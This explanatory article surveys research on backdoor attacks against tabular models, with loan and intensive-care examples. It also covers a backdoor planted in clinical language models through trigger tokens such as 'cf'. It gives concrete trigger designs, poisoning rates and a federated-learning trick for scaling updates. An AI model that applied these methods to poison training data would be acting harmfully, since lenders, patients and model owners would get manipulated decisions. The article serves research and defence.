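# Backdoor attacks on tabular data

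## What a backdoor attack on tabular data is

A backdoor attack makes a machine-learning model behave normally except on inputs that contain a pattern chosen by the attacker, called the trigger. The model assigns those inputs a label the attacker chose, called the target label. Tabular data are records in rows and columns, such as loan files, hospital charts or census returns. In a table, the trigger is a set of particular values, shifts in value or missing values in cells the attacker selects.

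Suppose a lender trains a model on past loans to predict whether applicants will repay, and an attacker slips altered records into the training data. Each altered record has a requested amount of 9,150, a term of 31 months, four dependants and the outcome "repaid". The trained model judges ordinary applications about as well as one trained on unaltered data would, but it approves nearly anyone who enters that amount, term and number of dependants, whatever their income or credit history. *Backdoor Attacks on Transformers for Tabular Data* (Pleiter, Tajalli and colleagues, 2023) uses a similar loan applicant as its example of a realistic threat.

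Backdoor attacks began with images. In *BadNets*, Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017) trained a classifier of handwritten digits to give a label chosen by the attacker to any image with one bright pixel in the bottom right corner. It did so for at least 99.91% of the images with the pixel, and its error on clean images was at most 0.17 percentage points higher than that of a network trained without the backdoor. They also put a backdoor in a detector of US traffic signs, which then labelled more than 90% of stop signs with a small sticker as speed-limit signs. When they stuck a yellow Post-it note on a real stop sign and photographed it, the detector classified the sign as a speed-limit sign with 95% confidence.

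Research has since moved well beyond single-pixel triggers. *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain*, a survey by Abbasi, Zhang and colleagues (2025), covers triggers made of faint blended patterns, image warps, ordinary objects such as glasses, and patterns that a generator creates separately for each input. Some attackers edit the model's weights instead of the training data, in one case by flipping a single bit. *Backdoor Learning in Language Models and Vision-Language Models* (Lyu, 2025) extends the attack to text, including clinical notes. Tabular data has received far less attention. The taxonomy of attacks on machine learning from NIST (2025), the US standards institute, lists availability, privacy and evasion attacks under tabular data, but no backdoors.

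### Training, poisoning and activation

The lender starts with *n* records, each a row of entries *x* with a known outcome *y*. A model *F* has adjustable parameters θ, and training searches for the parameters that make the total loss small, where the loss 𝓛 is a penalty that grows as the prediction departs from the recorded label. The attacker takes *m* of the records, writes the trigger into them, and usually sets their labels to the target label. Tajalli, Koffas and Picek (2025), in *CatBack*, write the resulting objective as a loss on clean records plus a loss on poisoned ones:

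$$\theta^* = \arg\min_{\theta}\left[\sum_{i=1}^{n-m}\mathcal{L}(F_\theta(x_i),y_i)+\sum_{j=1}^{m}\mathcal{L}(F_\theta(\hat{x}_j),\hat{y}_j)\right]$$

The hats mark poisoned entries and labels. The attacker does not have to interfere with the training procedure, because a lender who runs standard training on the contaminated table minimises both sums without knowing that there are two. The sums rarely conflict because clean records almost never contain the trigger. The model can therefore fit the poisoned records with a rule that rarely affects clean ones. If many clean applicants asked for 9,150 over 31 months with four dependants, and half of them defaulted, the sums would conflict, and the attack would become either less stealthy or less reliable.

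Gu and colleagues describe what the model has to learn as two networks, one that does the intended job and one that only detects the trigger, joined by a final layer that overrides the first when the second detects the trigger. The user usually fixes the architecture, so the attacker cannot add a second network and has to make a single set of weights do both jobs. In the digit classifier, they found first-layer filters that seemed to do nothing except recognise the trigger.

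A backdoor activates after deployment, when someone submits an input containing the trigger. NIST notes that backdoors are the only attacks in the literature that need control of both training data and test data. In tabular data, the trigger must therefore be in columns that the person activating it can set. A loan applicant, for example, can choose the amount and the term but not the credit score, which a credit bureau supplies.

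The attacker also has to decide whether to change the labels. In a dirty-label attack, the attacker changes the labels of poisoned records to the target label. Some loans that ended in default are then marked "repaid", and an auditor with the payment ledger could catch the mismatch. In a clean-label attack, the labels stay as they were. The attacker of the lender's model would add the trigger only to loans that borrowers really did repay, and hope that the model ties repayment to the trigger rather than to income or credit history. This hides the attack better, but the model can also predict those labels from other features, and the attacker can poison only records that already have the target label. *Space Over Statistic, Retraining Over Ranking* (2026) deals with label-only attacks, in which the attacker flips labels and leaves every training input unchanged.

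### Four measures and a worked example

The poisoning rate is the share of training records the attacker has altered, so 50 altered loans among 5,000 make 1%. The other measures come from test records that played no part in training:

- Clean accuracy is the attacked model's accuracy on inputs without the trigger. It means something only next to the accuracy of an unattacked model.
- The attack success rate is the share of test inputs with the trigger that the attacked model assigns to the target label.
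- The baseline trigger rate is the share of test inputs with the trigger that an unattacked model already assigns to the target label.

Suppose the lender tests on ten applications, five from people who repaid and five from people who defaulted, and the target label is "repaid". In this example, the attacked and unattacked models agree on every application until someone adds the trigger.

| Application | True outcome | Either model, no trigger | Unattacked model, trigger added | Attacked model, trigger added |
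|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–4 | repaid | repaid | repaid | repaid |
| 5 | repaid | default | default | repaid |
| 6 | default | default | default | default |
| 7–8 | default | default | default | repaid |
| 9 | default | default | repaid | repaid |
| 10 | default | repaid | repaid | repaid |

Without the trigger, both models misclassify applications 5 and 10, so each has a clean accuracy of 8/10, or 80%, and the attack has not reduced accuracy. With the trigger, the attacked model predicts "repaid" nine times, an attack success rate of 90%. But the unattacked model predicts "repaid" six times on the same altered inputs, a baseline trigger rate of 60%. The backdoor itself changed three decisions, on applications 5, 7 and 8.

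The attack success rate depends on which records are counted. The survey's formula draws triggered inputs from the whole test set. Khan and Abusaqer (2026), in *Empirical Evaluation of Data Poisoning Attacks in Supervised Learning*, count only records whose true label differs from the target, which seems the better practice. On the five defaulters above, the attack success rate is 4/5 and the baseline is 2/5. Leaving out the applicants who repaid removes the easiest successes, but the baseline stays above zero because the unattacked model already misclassifies application 10 and the trigger's values make application 9 look like a good risk.

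An attack success rate of 60% could mean that a backdoor barely works if the task has two classes, as many tabular tasks do (repay or default, fraud or no fraud). With two evenly sized classes, an unattacked model that ignores the trigger already gives the target label to about half of all triggered inputs, compared with about a tenth with ten evenly sized classes.

The values in the trigger can raise the baseline further. On HIGGS, a two-class dataset from particle physics, Pleiter and colleagues built a trigger from common column values and found that a clean model already predicted the target class in most cases. A high success rate there therefore reflects the chosen values as much as the backdoor.

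Imbalanced classes cause the same problem. In the credit-card fraud data that Tajalli and colleagues use, 99.8% of records belong to class 0. For target 0, they report a success rate of 99.86% on one of their models at poisoning rates of 1%, 2% and 5%. If the triggered records came from the whole test set, a model that ignored the trigger would score about the same, so this result is almost no evidence that the backdoor works. Their 99.99% success rate for target 1, the rare class, is real evidence that it does.

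Measuring the baseline, which is how often a trigger succeeds on an unattacked model, takes little effort. *BadNets* addressed it for digits by checking that the corner used for the trigger was always dark in clean images. *Poisoning-based Backdoor Attacks for Arbitrary Target Label with Positive Triggers* (2024), also on images, reports that its triggers succeeded on 41% to 76% of inputs to an unattacked classifier and on 82% to 97% after poisoning. Roughly half or more of the final success rate therefore existed before poisoning. Abbasi and colleagues do not include this baseline in their list of common metrics.

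### Where the attacker gets in

The weakest attacker can only contaminate a data source. *Checkerboard* (2026) describes a victim who assembles training data from several outside suppliers, one of whom is hostile. That supplier can alter a limited share of the records but cannot change the architecture, the training procedure or the optimiser. In one scenario from *Removing the Trigger, Not the Backdoor* (2026), an attacker poisons a whole dataset and publishes it on GitHub or Hugging Face for others to download. This attacker sees every record but still has no control over the training. The victim holds the poisoned records and could in principle find them.

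When training is outsourced, the attacker can be the contractor who trains the model. In the version that Gu and colleagues describe, a user specifies the network, a contractor trains it, and the user accepts the result if its accuracy on a private validation set reaches an agreed threshold. The contractor can add records, change the learning rate or set the weights by hand. Only the validation set is hidden from the contractor, which hardly hinders the attack because validation records do not contain the trigger. The user cannot find the poisoned records by inspecting the training data because they never see those records.

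The third route is a tampered model that a victim downloads and adapts. The attacker can edit the model's weights, possibly without any of the original training data, but can't control what the victim does next. Retraining may weaken the backdoor without removing it. Gu and colleagues retrained the last layers of their backdoored US traffic-sign network on clean Swedish signs. The resulting network was 74.9% accurate on clean images and 61.6% accurate on images with the trigger. In a Swedish network built from a US network without a backdoor, accuracy fell only from 72.7% to 70.2%.

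Papers also classify attackers by what they know, but they don't always use the labels the same way. A white-box attacker knows everything about the system, and a black-box attacker, in NIST's usage, knows almost nothing. Tajalli and colleagues use "black-box" for an attacker who has the full training dataset but does not know the victim's architecture, which is a grey-box attacker under NIST's definitions. "Black-box" results on tables may therefore assume more access than the term suggests.

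### Evasion and ordinary poisoning

An evasion attack targets a trained model that nobody has tampered with. The attacker searches for a small change to one input that pushes it over the decision boundary, so the attack relies on mistakes the model already makes. Gu and colleagues compare such inputs to bugs in non-malicious models. A backdoor attacker instead creates the mistake, and can choose a convenient trigger and reuse it on any record.

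Availability poisoning also tampers with the training data, but only to make the model worse for everyone, and ordinary testing tends to expose it. Khan and Abusaqer compared it with backdoor poisoning on 8,000 training images of handwritten digits. Random wrong labels on 20% of the images lowered the accuracy of logistic regression from 90.1% to 83.0%. When 20% of the images instead carried a white square and the target label, accuracy was 89.8% and the attack success rate was 98.8%. Testing accuracy does not reliably reveal random wrong labels either, since the same labels lowered the accuracy of a random forest, a model that averages many decision trees, by less than one point.

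### The models under attack

Logistic regression multiplies each column by a weight, adds up the results and converts the sum into a probability. It cannot give a combination of entries its own weight, so the trigger columns must outweigh all the others when the results are added. A trigger therefore works better with extreme or unusual values, like a white square in a corner that is normally blank in images of digits, than with a rare combination of ordinary values.

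XGBoost is a widely used program for gradient-boosted trees. It builds many small decision trees in sequence, each correcting errors left by the earlier ones. Every tree splits the data on thresholds, such as whether the term exceeds 30 months, and a few of these splits can isolate a trigger exactly.

Recurrent networks handle records that extend over time, such as hourly vital signs in intensive care. They process one time step after another, updating a running summary that they use to make the prediction. A trigger can therefore stretch over many hours.

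Three neural networks built for tables recur in this research. TabNet works in several steps and learns at each step which columns to use. FT-Transformer converts every column into a vector of numbers and applies attention, which lets each column's vector take in information from the others. SAINT does the same and adds attention between rows, so the prediction for one row can draw on others.

Neural networks for tabular data are about as accurate as tree-based models. On a dataset of forest cover types, Pleiter and colleagues measured 94% for TabNet, 95% for FT-Transformer and 96% for both SAINT and XGBoost. Financial firms often prefer trees because regulators expect decisions that a person can explain. An attacker who contaminates a data source without knowing which type of model the victim will train has to choose a trigger that works on both.

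## How tables differ from images and text

Researchers developed most backdoor triggers for images and text, so the obvious way to attack a table is to reuse one. Take a patient in intensive care whose chart a hospital feeds to a model that predicts survival or death. Three hours of the chart might look like this:

| Entry | 8:00 | 9:00 | 10:00 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Height (cm) | 172 | 172 | 172 |
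| Systolic blood pressure (mmHg) | 118 | 124 | 121 |
| Diastolic blood pressure (mmHg) | 76 | 80 | 78 |
| Temperature (°C) | 37.1 | | 37.4 |
| Lactate (mmol/L) | | | 1.8 |
| Admission: emergency | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Admission: planned | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Admission: transfer | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Three cells are empty because nobody took those measurements. The attacker wants the model to predict death for any chart with the trigger, perhaps to get a patient treated sooner.

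Pleiter and colleagues list four properties of tables that affect a trigger: each column has its own distribution, categories exclude one another, columns have no spatial order, and some columns influence the prediction far more than others. *Not All Datasets Are Born Equal* (Mathov, Levy and colleagues, 2020), which studies evasion attacks rather than backdoors, adds missing values, columns that an attacker cannot change in real life, and rules that connect columns.

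### Putting a patch on the chart

Gu and colleagues put a bright trigger in the bottom right corner of digit images. The equivalent here is to set the four cells in the bottom right corner, "planned" and "transfer" at 9:00 and 10:00, to their highest value, 1. The patient is then an emergency admission at 8:00 and, from 9:00, an emergency admission, a planned admission and a transfer at the same time.

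The model needs numbers, so the hospital has replaced the admission type with one cell for each possible type. This is called one-hot encoding. For a category with *k* possible values, the cells must satisfy

$$x_l\in\{0,1\},\qquad \sum_{l=1}^{k}x_l=1$$

so exactly one of the *k* cells is 1. The patch makes the sum 3, and a one-line check on the encoded data would find every poisoned record. The attacker can only switch the patient from one type to another. That changes two cells together, and there is no faint version of it.

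An attacker who edits the hospital's original file, where a single cell holds the word "emergency", will not break this rule by accident, because the encoding happens later. The rule mainly constrains attackers who compute a trigger on the encoded numbers, as many image attackers do with pixels. These attackers rely on the gradient, which measures how a small change in each input affects the model's loss. Mathov and colleagues point out that the gradient has no correct interpretation for an unordered category, since there is no value halfway between "emergency" and "transfer".

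Every pixel in an ordinary greyscale image runs from 0 to 255, so "bright" means the same thing everywhere. If the attacker moves the patch up to the chart's rows for blood pressure and temperature, 255 is a very high systolic pressure and an impossible temperature. The attacker could instead use a high but possible value for each row, such as 220 for systolic pressure and 41.5 for temperature. But those values belong to a patient in serious danger, and an unattacked model might well predict death from them, which would give a high baseline trigger rate. Sometimes one column is enough to cause this, since a lactate of 15 suggests severe illness almost whatever the rest of the chart contains. Pleiter and colleagues call the effect of a small change in a column on the output its sensitivity, and note that changes to sensitive columns are powerful but more likely to attract attention.

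The shape of the patch also depends on the chart's arbitrary layout. Only the hours have a natural order. If the hospital sorts the rows alphabetically, the chart still describes the same patient, but cells that were neighbours may end up far apart. Shuffling the pixels of a photograph, by contrast, would destroy the image. Many image classifiers slide the same small filters across the whole picture, so they can recognise a patch by its shape. A decision tree that splits on temperature does not depend on which column is next to it, so the attacker has to choose each column by name and a value for it.

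### Adding faint noise

Another common image trigger is faint random noise over the whole picture. Joe, Mehra and colleagues (2021) explain why this fails on hospital charts in *Machine Learning with Electronic Health Records is vulnerable to Backdoor Trigger Attacks*. Suppose the attacker adds random noise with a standard deviation of 3 to the filled cells. Systolic pressure might go from 118, 124 and 121 to 120, 121 and 125, which are all plausible readings. But the 8:00 temperature might drop from 37.1 to 33.9, which is hypothermia. Lactate could fall from 1.8 to −0.7, which is impossible, and the emergency cell could rise from 1 to 2.3.

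Scaling the noise to each column helps only partly. Suppose the attacker adds noise of about a tenth of the column's spread between patients. For height that is about 1 cm, so a patient might measure 173 cm at 8:00, 171 at 9:00 and 172 at 10:00. Each value is plausible on its own, but a patient's height doesn't change from hour to hour. Joe and colleagues also use height as an example of a value that the trigger must keep nearly constant over a stay in intensive care, while blood pressure can vary much more.

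Columns also depend on each other. Systolic pressure is the peak during a heartbeat and diastolic pressure is the low point between beats, so the second cannot exceed the first. A trigger with a systolic pressure of 90 and a diastolic pressure of 95 uses two values that both occur in real charts, in a combination that does not. Mathov and colleagues give the example of a year of birth later than the year of death. They call a changed record *x*\* with label *y* consistent if

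$$P(X=x^*\mid y)>\varepsilon$$

for a chosen threshold ε, which means that real records with that label are likely enough to have those values. Because the probability depends on the label, a record can be ordinary for one label and strange for another. This is awkward for a dirty-label backdoor attack. If the attacker takes the chart of a patient who recovered easily and relabels it "died", the entries have to be plausible for someone who died.

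Tables can also have missing values. In the intensive-care data that Joe and colleagues use, about 57% of the values are missing, and an empty cell has no value to add noise to. If the attacker fills the empty cells anyway, a patient who had a single lactate test appears to have been tested every hour. If the attacker skips them, the average chart loses more than half of the trigger, and the lost part differs from patient to patient. The hospital's software may then fill the gaps using a rule, such as repeating the last measurement, which is called imputation. A change to the 8:00 temperature would also appear in an empty 9:00 cell. Some models also receive a mask, a grid of zeros and ones that marks which cells hold real measurements.

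All this leaves the word "faint" without a clear meaning. Image researchers usually measure a change δ with a norm, such as its straight-line length

$$\|\delta\|_2=\sqrt{\delta_1^2+\dots+\delta_d^2}$$

which is workable because all *d* pixels have the same unit. On the chart, adding 4 mmHg to the systolic pressure and adding 4 °C to the temperature are both changes of length 4. The first is routine and the second turns 37.4 into 41.4. Dividing by each column's standard deviation removes the units but still rates a 1 cm change in height as tiny. In one-hot form, every switch between admission types has length √2, even if a doctor would consider two of the types nearly equivalent.

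Joe and colleagues call such norms "utterly inappropriate" for health records and use the Mahalanobis distance, which accounts for how measurements normally vary together. Mathov and colleagues prefer to count the changed columns. According to *TabularBench* (2024), a benchmark for evasion attacks on tables, nobody has tested the proposed measures against human judgement or compared them with one another. Image researchers have a default measure, though *Imperceptible Adversarial Attacks on Tabular Data* (2019) describes a continuing debate in which some researchers want changes nobody can see and others accept a visible patch if it is small.

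### Adding a rare word

Attackers of text models often insert a rare word. *Weight Poisoning Attacks on Pre-trained Models* (2020) gives the example of film reviews with the letters "cf" added. The attacked model classified the reviews as negative without the letters and positive with them, at close to 100% confidence. The letters are meaningless and the rest of the review stays intact, so they are unlikely to change how an unattacked model classifies it.

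The attacker cannot add an extra word to the patient's chart, because every record has the same columns and the model takes a fixed number of them. Putting "cf" in an existing cell does not work either. A temperature cell accepts only numbers, and the hospital's list of admission types has three entries, none of which is "cf". If "cf" were entered as the admission type, the encoding software would, depending on its settings, either stop with an error or write 0 in all three cells, which again breaks the one-hot rule. The attacker can only overwrite a real entry with another permitted one, which replaces some information about the patient with another meaningful value.

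The method does work on the same hospital's written notes. Lyu, Bi and colleagues (*BadCLM*, 2024) attacked language models that use notes from the first 48 hours in intensive care to predict whether a patient will die in hospital. The notes came from MIMIC-III, a public database of intensive-care records that Joe and colleagues also use. The training set had 14,068 hospital visits, of which 1,852 ended in death.

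Lyu and colleagues inserted trigger tokens such as "mn" and "cf" into some of the training notes and changed those notes' labels. They also altered the training procedure, which an attacker who only supplies poisoned data could not do. The models contain many attention heads, which determine how much each word draws on the others. Lyu and colleagues added a loss term that pushes a random subset of these heads to concentrate on the trigger, and left the other heads to work normally.

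They tested four models first trained on different kinds of text, from Wikipedia and books (BERT) to hospital notes (ClinicalBERT). They measured ordinary performance by the AUC, the probability that a model assigns a higher risk to a random patient who died than to a random patient who survived.

| Model | Attack success rate | AUC with backdoor | AUC without backdoor |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 88% | 0.76 | 0.77 |
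| ClinicalBERT | 91% | 0.79 | 0.79 |
| BioBERT | 90% | 0.75 | 0.76 |
| BioRoberta | 91% | 0.86 | 0.83 |

In a further test on ClinicalBERT, the attack succeeded 90.3% of the time both when it turned deaths into survivals and when it turned survivals into deaths. Clean accuracy was 89.5% and 89.1%, respectively. These results come without a baseline trigger rate. This makes the rate for turning deaths into survivals harder to interpret, because 88% of the test patients survived and an unattacked model may already miss many of the deaths.

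The other direction, from survival to death, is better evidence. Without the trigger, the model's accuracy of 89.1% on 3,107 test visits means it made about 339 errors. Even if every error were a survivor classified as a death, that would be only 12% of the 2,748 survivors, compared with 90% when the trigger is present.

A clinician would probably read past the trigger "cf" in a note. Chang, Liu and colleagues (2024) observe in *SoK*, a survey of attacks on healthcare AI, that clinical texts naturally contain typing errors, misspellings and abbreviations. "CF" is also a normal abbreviation for cystic fibrosis, so it might activate the backdoor for patients who have the disease.

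An odd number in a patient's chart, like an odd string of letters in a note, may be an innocent mistake. A temperature of 73.1 is probably 37.1 with two digits swapped. Software can delete any temperature outside a fixed range without understanding the patient's condition, which also removes any backdoor trigger that relies on such a value. Notes cannot be filtered this way because a hospital cannot list in advance every string of letters that may appear in them.

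Unlike a table, a note has room for a meaningless addition, which helps an attacker. Discrete entries do not explain the difference, because text has them too. Lyu and colleagues list discrete tokens among the reasons language models are difficult to attack.

### Getting the trigger into a real record

A trigger that passes every check is still useless if nobody can produce it in the target record, such as a particular patient's chart. *Feature Importance Guided Attack* (2021), a paper on evasion, points out that changed pixels directly form a valid image, while a changed row in a table rarely corresponds directly to anything in the real world. Mathov and colleagues call a column immutable if the attacker cannot change it in real life, and they require the modified record *x*\* to match the original in all such columns. Their examples include a patient's blood type, a customer's past transactions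 and the size of a property.

Which columns are immutable depends on the attacker. For example, patients cannot change their height, but a nurse can enter a false one in their records. Chang and colleagues note that patients usually have no access to the hospital's systems, though they supply some data, especially in telemedicine. They might falsify this data to get a false diagnosis that moves them up a waiting list for surgery. Clinicians and nurses control the records that the model receives, and some might manipulate its output to bill for unnecessary treatment. Criminals can break into hospital systems through outdated software, which many hospitals still run.

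Joe and colleagues point out that adding a ready-made trigger takes so little computation that an intruder could do it from even a simple medical device. But a device that measures only blood pressure could not set the lactate value, and a trigger that covers 48 hours requires the intruder to keep access for that long or rewrite the stored chart afterwards.

Experiments generally leave this problem out. Pleiter, Tajalli, Joe and their colleagues all write the trigger directly into the test records, so their success rates apply only to attackers who have already solved it. In *Attacking Tabular Foundation Models*, Nassiri, Challa and colleagues (2026) acknowledge a similar limit in their evasion experiments on network traffic, where the values that mislead the model may not correspond to traffic that anyone could send.

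### Harder to design, to hide or to make work

Tajalli and colleagues describe backdoor attacks on tabular data as "particularly challenging". This could mean that the attacks are harder to design, to hide or to make work, and the evidence is much stronger for some of these claims than for others.

Triggers are harder to design for tables than for images. A patch, noise and a rare word were all tried on the patient's chart, and none worked without substantial changes. An optimiser can adjust thousands of pixels freely in an image, but in a table it has to respect ranges, categories and rules between columns, some of which only a specialist would know. Mathov and colleagues had to train a second model to turn mixed columns into continuous numbers before they could search for changes. However, a backdoor attacker has to design only one trigger, and can avoid optimisation by choosing values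 that already occur in the data, as Pleiter and colleagues did. The extra difficulty probably wouldn't stop anyone who has a copy of the table.

Whether a trigger is harder to hide in a table than in an image depends on who is inspecting the data. Software can check a whole table's ranges, categories and simple rules in seconds, while comparable rules for photographs are difficult to write. Tables also tend to have far fewer columns than images have pixels, so even a small trigger takes up a noticeable share of the record. In the example chart, a three-cell trigger takes up an eighth of the cells.

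On the other hand, people look at photographs but seldom read thousands of table rows. Pleiter and colleagues remark that tables are primarily for machines. Even someone who read the rows would have no reason to notice a value in the normal range. Tajalli and colleagues add that an attack can be perceptible in the input and still escape every detection method, including those that examine the model's internal behaviour. The claim that triggers are harder to hide in tables is therefore plausible for routine data checks, but it is unproven in general because there is no agreed measure for comparing table triggers with image triggers.

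Backdoor attacks are arguably harder to make work on tables because tables have few unused values that could serve as a trigger. The corner of a digit image is dark in every clean image, so an attacker can place a trigger there. Most permitted values in a table already occur in clean records with other labels, which makes them weaker triggers. Tajalli and colleagues also argue that columns correlate only weakly, which leaves the attacker no spatial structure to exploit.

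A single table column, such as lactate, has a meaning of its own, whereas a single pixel carries little information because most of the information in an image lies in how the pixels fit together. The model may already rely on that column, so a few poisoned records might be enough to tie one of its values to the target label. Pleiter and colleagues use this difference to explain why larger triggers help less on tables than on images. In most of their tests, one column with an out-of-range value already gave a success rate near 100%.

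Tajalli and colleagues adapted an image patch to tables as a comparison for their own attack. The original patch was an 8-by-8 square on a digit image, which covers 64 of 784 pixels, or about 8% (the paper prints 0.08%). They changed the same share of a table's columns, setting each to a random value from its valid range. In the Adult Census Income data, which has 12 columns, 8% is about one column.

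On forest cover, credit-card and particle-physics data, this trigger succeeded at least 99.9% of the time on all four models. Its success rate on the census data ranged from 53% for TabNet to almost 100% for XGBoost, and on bank marketing data from 73% to almost 100% for the same two models. So this crude trigger usually worked, although a set of separate columns, each with its own value, has little in common with the original patch.

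Nassiri and colleagues needed to poison only 10 of 2,000 rows (0.5%) to attack TabPFN-2.5 and TabICL, pretrained models that receive labelled rows with each query instead of training on them. On one network traffic dataset, TabPFN-2.5 classified 95.9% of malicious records with the trigger as benign, and TabICL classified 99.7% as benign. But all the columns were numerical, and the trigger set the chosen ones to ten standard deviations above their mean. Values so far outside the normal range are easy for both a model and a range check to detect. When Pleiter and colleagues used common values instead, they had to poison up to 3% of the training records to get similar success rates.

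## Triggers that set fixed values in a few columns

The simplest trigger for a table overwrites the same few columns with the same values in every poisoned record. Xie, Huang and colleagues (2020) tried this on loan records in *DBA*, a study of federated learning, in which each participant trains a copy of a shared model on its own data and a server averages the resulting changes to update the shared model. The server never sees the data, so it cannot check them for odd values.

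### A trigger divided among three participants

Xie and colleagues used loan records from Lending Club, an American platform on which investors funded personal loans. They treated each state as one participant and trained a small neural network to sort loans into nine statuses, such as "Current" or "Fully Paid". Three of the participants were attackers. In 10 of the 64 records in each training batch, each attacker overwrote two columns with values slightly above the highest in the data and changed their labels to the target label.

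Together, the six values describe a borrower with 20 bankruptcies, 100 tax liens, 100 negative entries in public records, 20 accounts in arrears, 10 accounts that are 120 days overdue and 80 that were at least 90 days overdue in the past two years. A loan officer would notice such a record, but the attackers' records never leave their computers during training, and no single attacker's records contain all six values.

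The target label was a rare status for repaid loans that did not meet the lender's credit policy. Only 1,988 of about 2.26 million loans have this label, and the success rate excludes them. A high success rate is therefore hard to explain without a backdoor, although 20 bankruptcies alone might suggest a loan outside the credit policy.

The attackers either took part in every round or took part once each. An attacker with only one chance has to make it count, because the server computes

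$$G_{t+1}=G_t+\frac{\eta}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(L_i-G_t)$$

where *G* is the shared model, *L* is a participant's retrained copy, *n* is the number of participants in the round and η is the server's learning rate. With *n* = 10 and η = 0.1, each participant's change counts for one hundredth. An attacker who multiplies the change by 100 cancels this out and more or less replaces the shared model with the backdoored copy. In later rounds, the honest participants gradually train the backdoor away.

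Xie and colleagues compared the three attackers with a single attacker who used all six columns. The divided trigger succeeded more often when the attackers took part in every round, and it lasted longer when they took part only once. Xie and colleagues concluded that dividing a trigger makes the attack stronger.

Lian, Zeng and Wang (2026), in *SoK: Splitting the Trigger or Adding Attackers?*, object that this comparison divides the trigger and adds attackers at the same time. They added a test in which several attackers all use the complete trigger. Over 875 training runs, adding attackers raised the success rate by 7.5 to 83.4 percentage points on average, depending on the set-up. Dividing the trigger among the same number of attackers changed the rate by −16.5 to +18.5 points.

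Xie and colleagues had partly anticipated this objection. On the loan data, the divided trigger still did better than a single attacker who submitted three updates, each with a third of the poisoned records. But that attacker had only one participant's data, so the test is inconclusive. Lian and colleagues used only images, where dividing the trigger helped when the pieces were far apart, in the corners. Columns have no distance between them, so it is unclear whether this benefit could carry over to tables.

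The server can also replace plain averaging with a rule that limits unusual updates. One such rule, RFA, uses a kind of median. On the loan data, it delayed the single attacker by over 20 rounds more than it delayed the three attackers. FoolsGold, which gives less weight to participants who send similar updates, failed to separate the loan attackers from honest participants. Stricter rules that discard outlying updates worked better. Both versions of the attack did badly against Multi-Krum and failed against Bulyan.

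### Choosing columns and values

Pleiter and colleagues, whose paper was first titled *Tabdoor*, adapted this attack to ordinary training on a single table. They put the complete trigger into every poisoned record and reduced it from six columns to between one and three. They assume the attacker has the training data but does not know which model the victim will use.

The attacker trains other models to find out which columns matter. Pleiter and colleagues used TabNet and four models that combine decision trees: XGBoost, LightGBM, CatBoost and a random forest. Each model produces an importance score for every column, which reflects how much the model relies on that column. The researchers averaged the scores over three training runs and all five models, and placed most of their triggers in the top three columns.

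For an out-of-bounds trigger, they set each chosen column to

$$v=\max+0.1\,(\max-\min)$$

which lies above the highest real value by a tenth of the column's range. For an in-bounds trigger, they used the column's most frequent value.

Take the forest cover data, in which each record describes a plot of 30 by 30 metres and the label is one of seven types of forest. Elevation runs from 1,859 to 3,858 metres. The range is 1,999 metres, so the out-of-bounds value is 3,858 + 199.9, or about 4,057 metres when rounded down. The most frequent elevation, 2,968 metres, is the in-bounds value. The same steps give the other values for this dataset, and the Lending Club triggers follow the same pattern:

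| Dataset | Column | Out-of-bounds value | In-bounds value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forest cover | Elevation (m) | 4,057 | 2,968 |
| Forest cover | Distance to a road (m) | 7,828 | 150 |
| Forest cover | Distance to a past fire (m) | 7,890 | 618 |
| Lending Club | Grade | 8 | 2 |
| Lending Club | Sub-grade | 39 | 10 |
| Lending Club | Interest rate (%) | 34.089 | 10.99 |

An attacker using a one-column trigger can poison the record of a spruce plot at 2,900 metres. The attacker changes the elevation to 4,057 metres and the label to aspen, the target label, and leaves the other values unchanged. A check for impossible elevations would find the record.

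An in-bounds trigger passes that check because each of its values is common. It always uses three columns, and no real record in any of the datasets has all three values together. This is unremarkable in the forest data, where few plots share exactly the same elevation and distances. But in the loan data, grades and sub-grades take only a few values each and are closely tied to the interest rate, so someone who checks columns against each other could notice a combination that appears in none of the almost 589,000 real loans.

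### How well the attack works

The first version of the study covered TabNet, SAINT and FT-Transformer on the forest data, Lending Club loans, the particle-physics data HIGGS and a synthetic dataset. The September 2025 revision adds astronomical data from the Sloan Digital Sky Survey (SDSS) and two models, XGBoost and DeepFM (a neural network originally designed to predict clicks). Pleiter and colleagues report that the attack also works on both models.

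In the first version of the study, a trigger that set one column to an out-of-bounds value had a success rate of about 100% on every dataset and model at a poisoning rate of 3%, even when it used the least effective column. More effective columns needed much lower poisoning rates. TabNet learned the forest trigger from about 37 poisoned records, or 0.01% of the training set. Clean accuracy hardly changed.

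The forest result is also good evidence that the backdoor causes the misclassification. An unattacked model assigns plots with very high elevations to krummholz, the stunted trees that grow near the timberline. After poisoning, the model assigns them to aspen, so the trigger overrides the usual effect of high elevation.

Adding a second and third column to the trigger slightly lowered the poisoning rate needed, but the benefit mostly disappeared above 0.5% poisoning. The main exception was SAINT on the forest data, where the success rate of a one-column trigger could stay below 99% even at 1% poisoning. SAINT was the hardest model to attack overall, and FT-Transformer was the easiest. Pleiter and colleagues suspected that SAINT's attention between rows made it less sensitive to the trigger. When they removed this attention, the attack succeeded more often at the same poisoning rate, but accuracy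 fell by about two percentage points.

At very low poisoning rates on the loan data, one-column triggers succeeded more often than three-column triggers. The backdoor does not cause this difference, which also appears with no poisoning. A clean model makes some errors that can count as successful attacks. A small trigger leaves these errors in place, whereas a larger one may push the prediction towards the other class.

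In-bounds triggers could require poisoning 3% of the training data, which is about 11,000 records in a set the size of the forest data. Their rule is harder for a model to learn because only the combination of all three values predicts the target label. Most models still reached an attack success rate of about 100%, but SAINT averaged only about 90% on SDSS.

On HIGGS, the baseline trigger rate of the in-bounds trigger was nearly 90%. Poisoning could therefore add only slightly more than 10 percentage points, and getting close to 100% took up to 100 times as much poisoning as the out-of-bounds trigger. If *a* is the attack success rate and *b* is the baseline trigger rate, a fairer measure is

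$$\frac{a-b}{1-b}$$

which is the share of the remaining inputs that the backdoor wins over, as long as it loses none of the others. With a baseline of 90%, a success rate of 95% sounds excellent but means that the backdoor won over only half of them.

The choice of columns probably caused this problem. The HIGGS trigger set three of the most important columns to typical values, which largely determined the prediction even without poisoning. A trigger in less important columns would probably have a lower baseline.

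### Leaving the labels unchanged

Pleiter and colleagues also tried a clean-label attack with one out-of-bounds column. On the forest data, the attack on TabNet needed to poison about 2% of the target class's 6,075 training records. That is 121 records, roughly three times as many as in the dirty-label attack.

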